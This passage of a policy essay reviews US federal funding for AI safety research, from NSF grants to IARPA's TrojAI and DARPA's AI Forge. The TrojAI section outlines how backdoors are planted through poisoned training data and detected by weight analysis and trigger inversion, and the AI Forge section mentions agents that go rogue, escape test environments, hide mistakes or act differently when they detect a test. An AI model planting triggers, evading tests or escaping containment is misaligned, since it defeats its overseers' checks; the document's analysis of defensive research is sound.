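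The government could act quickly without this much secrecy. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately for a short period, but require them to give the developer their evidence within days and defend the decision before a judge if they wanted to extend it. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

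The standard for a suspension would be harder to write, but a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others is a starting point. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Companies should not write the test for when the government may stop them by themselves. Still, under the first criterion alone, both sides in June would have had to address whether weaker models could already do the same thing.

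## Federal money for AI safety research

Before officials suspend a dangerous model, or let it back onto the market, they need a reliable way to tell whether its safeguards work. Researchers are still developing methods for this, and some of this work depends on federal grants. Federal programmes with published budgets spend roughly $25 million to $42 million a year on AI safety research, depending on what counts as safety research. That is probably around 1 percent of the government's total spending on AI research, though that total is uncertain.

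### How a research dollar reaches a laboratory

Congress first authorises funding for an agency or programme and then appropriates the money, often much less than it authorised. For fiscal 2024, Congress had authorised more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, but it appropriated about $9 billion.

Congress rarely picks individual AI projects. NSF divides its appropriation among programmes and publishes calls for proposals. It published one such call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and in January 2024. An NSF programme officer reviews each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts, who judge whether it would advance knowledge and benefit society. For *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, they also judged how applicants planned to back up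 their safety claims.

The programme officer then makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months, but only a grants officer can commit the money. A researcher who starts hiring before the money is committed does so at their own risk.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, give individual programme managers more power. A manager typically sets a technical goal, hires several teams to pursue it and can drop the ones that make little progress.

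### Where a new administration can step in

Congress can reject a president's proposed budget cuts. For fiscal 2026, Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, but Congress provided $8.75 billion.

The administration has more control over what the money pays for. An agency can reword a call for proposals or not repeat a programme. In August 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which requires political appointees to review new calls and awards. It also directs agencies to write grant terms that let them end a project that no longer serves their priorities.

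Agencies can cancel existing grants too. Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated more than a thousand, many of which funded work on diversity in science or on misinformation. That August, the Supreme Court indicated that researchers must bring most such disputes to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally doesn't order an agency to restart a project.

Refusing to spend an appropriation at all is harder, because a 1974 law requires the president to ask Congress to cancel it. In 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel foreign aid funding so late in the fiscal year that billions of dollars expired before Congress acted.

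AI safety does not seem to have been a main target of the cuts, but a laboratory planning a four-year project now has to consider whether the government will still want to fund its subject in the third year.

### What counts as safety research

Most definitions of AI safety research include four subjects. Interpretability research studies why a model behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within the limits its operator sets. Robustness research helps systems keep working under unusual conditions or deliberate attack, and evaluation research develops better tests.

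*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI safety research into 105 technical areas in 20 categories, including the physical security of the computers that run models. It leaves out governance and the study of AI's effects on society, which other lists include.

Federal programmes also define AI safety differently. NSF's 2023 call accepted work on robustness to rare events but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. AI Forge, a newer programme from DARPA and NSF, makes resistance to adversaries one of its main subjects. A study of how attackers plant hidden triggers in a model would therefore have been ineligible for the 2023 call but a good candidate for AI Forge.

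Some grants are borderline cases of AI safety research. VERITAS, a University of Illinois project with a three-year, $896,000 NSF grant, aims to protect the AI that scientists use in their research. According to Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026), the project will document where models and datasets come from and pilot the job of "AI Assurance Engineer" at a supercomputing centre. The engineer would scan model files for malicious behaviour and check how much freedom AI agents have. This is safety work in a fairly ordinary sense, but its purpose is to keep scientific results trustworthy.

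A Defense Department grant is harder to classify because it funds work on AI reasoning, and better reasoning makes a system more capable as well as more reliable. The grant provides $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Rutgers University to combine machine learning with logical reasoning (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). The researchers hope to make AI more reliable, more efficient, and better able to explain its conclusions.

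### What NSF has paid for

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is NSF's clearest safety programme. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Part of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If the planned $20 million includes that grant, the foundation supplied a quarter of the total. Its staff could observe the review and read the anonymous reports but could not take part in any proposal, and NSF made the decisions. This seems a sensible way for a government agency to accept private money without letting the donor choose who gets it.

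In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Many concern robots, vehicles or infrastructure. A Princeton team is working on a system that monitors self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary. University of Virginia researchers are testing self-driving software against rare but realistic situations that might make it fail. Virginia Tech and Berkeley are studying electricity networks.

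Only two of the 11 projects are clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, seeks mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is developing ways to check and enforce limits on the output of such systems. If both received an average share, about $2 million of the $10.9 million went to research on the kind of model that frontier companies build. More general projects may help too, such as one at Wisconsin on recognising data unlike a system's training data.

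#### The trustworthy AI institutes

NSF also funds larger research institutes. The closest to safety by name is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a consortium of four universities led by the University of Maryland. It has a $20 million award from NSF and NIST (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*).

In August 2026, TRAILS gave just over $515,000 to five new projects. One team will study why people respond differently to the same AI failure and which explanations restore their trust. Another is designing a certificate course for public health workers, and a third is trying to make autonomous drones safer. Some of this work is useful for understanding how people live with AI, but little of it would help an evaluator decide whether an agent can escape its test environment. It would therefore be misleading to count the whole $20 million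 as frontier safety research.

A later NSF call for institutes included the theme "Strengthening AI", with awards expected to start in fiscal 2025 (NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*). The theme's name could cover both safer AI and more powerful AI.

### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI programme is one of the few federal safety projects to have been completed. It dealt with backdoors, the hidden triggers that the institute also looks for in foreign models. For example, an attacker could poison the training data of a system that detects network intrusions, then include the trigger in their own traffic to avoid detection.

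IARPA announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and NIST tested them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches.

In weight analysis, a tester checks a model's weights for statistical oddities that could reveal a backdoor, without running the model. The method is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

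Trigger inversion works backwards to find the trigger itself. Suppose an attacker has trained a road-sign reader to mistake any sign with a small yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. The detector searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misread many different signs in the same way. If a tiny patch is enough, it may be a planted trigger. The method needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew.

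The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger.

Two important problems remain unsolved. The teams could reduce a backdoor's effect but could not be sure they had removed it without damaging the model. Their detection methods were also impractical for large language models, because these models accept an enormous number of possible texts and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

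This result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to scan a frontier model for backdoors, but it was still worth funding. A company that sells a detector has little reason to publicise its failures on the models its customers most want to check. NIST's tests on unseen models also made it hard for teams to exaggerate their success.

IARPA designed TrojAI before the current generation of language models existed, and the teams could not begin working on such models until Meta released the weights of LLaMA in February 2023. The final report came out almost seven years after the program was first announced. IARPA does not seem to have published the program's total cost.

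### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with NSF and the institute. This led directly to AI Forge, whose organisers held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In June they published DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which lists 15 research challenges.

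Several of the challenges match problems that evaluators and companies faced in 2026. DARPA wants test environments that can contain an agent even if it is untrustworthy, such as an "AI scientist" that goes rogue. It also wants evaluations that still predict real behaviour when a model detects a test. Another challenge is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without looking inside the model.

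DARPA argues that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. I find this only partly convincing. Frontier companies do a lot of interpretability and control research, and customers will pay for agents that are hard to hijack. The argument is stronger for specifically military problems, such as keeping a group of agents working together after an enemy has taken over some of them.

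#### How an AI Forge award works

Nearly 130 academic institutions responded to the first request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* page. The request also reached AI safety researchers through LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss their work (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*).

According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university then submits a summary of up to five pages to Riverside Research, the non-profit that runs the competition. A council drawn from the programme's participants selects some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each winner receives a 12-month contract, and the first round capped a project's budget at $1.5 million, including overheads. Winners also receive computing power and access to models through cloud services, in addition to that budget.

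A university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. This spreads the opportunity widely, but a university with several excellent AI laboratories must leave most of them out. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and staff from the national laboratories cannot take part, which excludes many people with relevant skills.

The Defense Department put AI Forge's budget at $40 million in a press release reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release does not include the number of years the budget covers. The full amount would fund 26 projects at the $1.5 million cap, or about one for every five interested institutions.

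In late August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round has since closed to applicants, but the organisers had apparently not announced any winners by early December. Their published agenda for the second round adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which means evidence that people can keep trusting a system as conditions change. It also adds a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research by themselves (GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*).

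In addition to its AI Forge project, DARPA invited proposals in February 2026 for CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can verify a system's conclusions (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The announcement did not include a budget.

### NIST, the Energy Department and section 2(e)

NIST mostly does its own research, but it also funds some outside work. In September 2024 it gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. One works on manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both have since joined the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science (NIST (2026)). The MITRE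 centres mainly aim to put AI to use, so they fit poorly in a count of safety research.

The Energy Department's AI-FORTS programme has a similar problem of definition. It defends energy systems against attackers who use AI, uses AI to strengthen cyber defences, and protects the AI that energy companies have installed. Only the last is about making AI itself safe. In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the department names AI-FORTS and says it intends to shift its cybersecurity research towards AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. The programme may therefore grow without much of the increase going to safety.

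In section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the White House budget office until 2 July 2026 to determine whether any federal grant programmes had "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing AI tools that find software flaws (Federal Register). The section provides no new money, so officials could only look for unspent funds in existing programmes and use them for the purposes for which Congress provided them. The order doesn't require the budget office to publish its answer or redirect any funds it finds.

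The government had already paid for such tools on a larger scale. DARPA's two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws ended in August 2025 with a first prize of $4 million. This research helps protect software from attackers who use AI, but it does not make an AI model easier to understand or control.

### How much of the AI research budget goes to safety?

The table converts the published sums into rough yearly amounts. It uses the length of each award, except for AI Forge and the Carnegie Mellon centre, where the periods are guesses.

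| Programme | Published sum | Period used | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | $40 million | 2 years | $20 million |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, without Open Philanthropy's share | $15 million | 3 years | $5 million |
| **Narrow total** | | | **$25 million** |
| The institute's own budget | $10 million | 1 year | $10 million |
| TRAILS | $20 million | 5 years | $4 million |
| Rutgers-led project on reliable reasoning | $7.5 million | 5 years | $1.5 million |
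| Carnegie Mellon testing centre | $6 million | 5 years | $1.2 million |
| VERITAS | $0.9 million | 3 years | $0.3 million |
| **Broad total** | | | **$42 million** |

AI Forge makes up most of the narrow total, so the total depends heavily on the guess about how many years its funding covers. The total rises to $45 million if DARPA and NSF spend the $40 million in one year, and falls to $15 million if they spread it over four.

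The total for all federal AI research is just as uncertain. The $3.3 billion in the February 2026 letter to PCAST may be a yearly figure or a five-year total. If it is yearly, safety receives 0.8 to 1.3 percent ($25 million to $42 million of $3.3 billion). If it covers five years, the yearly average is $660 million and safety's share is 4 to 6 percent. The yearly reading fits the letter's arithmetic better.

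These shares leave out any classified research, programmes without a published budget, and ordinary NSF grants on subjects such as interpretability. If those added $50 million a year, the broad total would be $92 million, or just under 3 percent of $3.3 billion. The comparison is also inexact, because much of AI Forge's money may come from the Defense Department and the $3.3 billion may not include all defence research.

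For comparison, in July 2026 the Energy Department made 278 awards for using AI in science under the Genesis Mission. Five went to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each worth $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work (UW–Madison (2026)). If the other awards were of similar size, the round cost between $139 million and $209 million, at least five times the narrow yearly total for safety research.

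#### Britain and private donors

UK AISI has awarded up to £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for projects that help society withstand the effects of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, which started in July 2025 with about £15 million from several governments, companies and foundations. The two programs total around $25 million, but that covers more than one year and includes other donors' money. Britain therefore probably spends less on such grants than the United States does, though its economy is only about an eighth as large.

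Private donors have at times spent more on AI safety than the federal government. Open Philanthropy allocated $46 million to AI safety in 2023, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025). NSF planned to spend $10 million on its safety programme that year, some of which came from Open Philanthropy.

The OpenAI Foundation has made the largest pledge, $25 billion for several causes, including technical work on resilience to AI. Even a few percent of that would exceed everything in the table, but nobody outside the foundation can say how much will go to safety research. The foundation controls OpenAI, so researchers who study the company's models might not want to depend on the foundation's money.

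### The case for public money

Safety research often benefits people who didn't pay for it. If one company discovers how to stop agents from hiding their mistakes, its competitors can copy the idea once it is public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this, along with high upfront costs, probably leads companies to do too little exploratory research. Companies have good reasons to improve the safeguards on their current products, but much less reason to fund a completely different way of building AI that might fail or might help everyone equally.

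Public grants can also support researchers who are free to report unfavourable findings. A university team doesn't lose its main employer if it shows that a popular safeguard doesn't work. Researchers inside a company may need permission to publish, while AI Forge requires its teams to share their work under permissive open-source licences. Their independence is limited because frontier companies helped choose AI Forge's challenges and will probably provide some of the models.

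Researchers think fairly modest sums would help. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress in particular areas. Of the 53 who answered, 52 named at least one area as both important and likely to benefit. Monitoring AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities ranked near the top.

I would treat the ranking with caution. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the highest-ranked area received just three ratings for importance. The organisers also invited many researchers because they had written leading papers in the areas under review, and these researchers may overestimate what a grant in their own field would achieve.

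### The objections

The most capable models belong to companies, which also own most of the computers that can train or run them. University researchers can use a frontier model through a cloud service, but they usually can't see its internal workings. This is a serious obstacle to interpretability research in particular. AI Forge tries to address this by bringing the companies into the programme, and NSF has promised to combine university talent with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise". NSF has not said whether companies will let researchers examine their models' weights.

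Open-weight models partly make up for outsiders' lack of access to closed ones. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier, and anyone with enough hardware can examine how they work. Methods that work on them will often work on closed models too. But the most worrying behaviour may appear first in the newest systems, which outsiders can't inspect.

Grants are also slow. NSF may take six months to review a proposal, and by the end of a four-year project the models that inspired it will be long out of date, as happened with TrojAI. To address this, AI Forge uses 12-month projects and plans a new call for proposals about every six months.

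The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated eight research areas as very important but unlikely to benefit much from $10 million over two years. These include some of the deepest work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. AI Forge offers a team at most $1.5 million and one year for interpretability, which is one of its main subjects. The programme seems better suited to building and testing tools than to answering the hardest scientific questions. Congress could fund a few longer projects alongside it without giving up the short ones.

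Another objection is that safety research can speed up AI development. Companies will give agents more freedom if they can control them better, and AI Forge's organisers say they hope their research will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Safety research is still worth funding, because companies will deploy agents anyway and better-controlled ones are less dangerous. But the objection does suggest giving priority to research that shows when a system is not ready for use.

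### What the Institute for Progress proposes

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, made its proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* in 2026, in response to a call by AI company employees for governments to slow the most advanced AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. They look for measures that would be useful even if AI systems never learn to do AI research largely by themselves.

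Two of the seven areas involve developing new technology. One is resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. The other is verification, which means finding ways for parties that don't trust each other to check compliance with an agreement about AI. For example, the United States and China might want to confirm, without revealing their models, that both are keeping to a limit on training runs.

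The economic case for public grants applies unusually well to verification. No company gains much from paying for a technology whose main customers would be governments that have not yet signed an agreement. The technology could take years to develop, so if governments wait until they need it to fund the research, it will come too late.

Fist and colleagues also want incentives for companies to move their own staff and computers from the riskiest research to making automation safer if AI research done by AI passes a danger threshold. Such incentives could matter more than any grant programme. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, about 800 times the broad yearly total for federal safety research, so even a small shift in company resources would exceed current federal spending.
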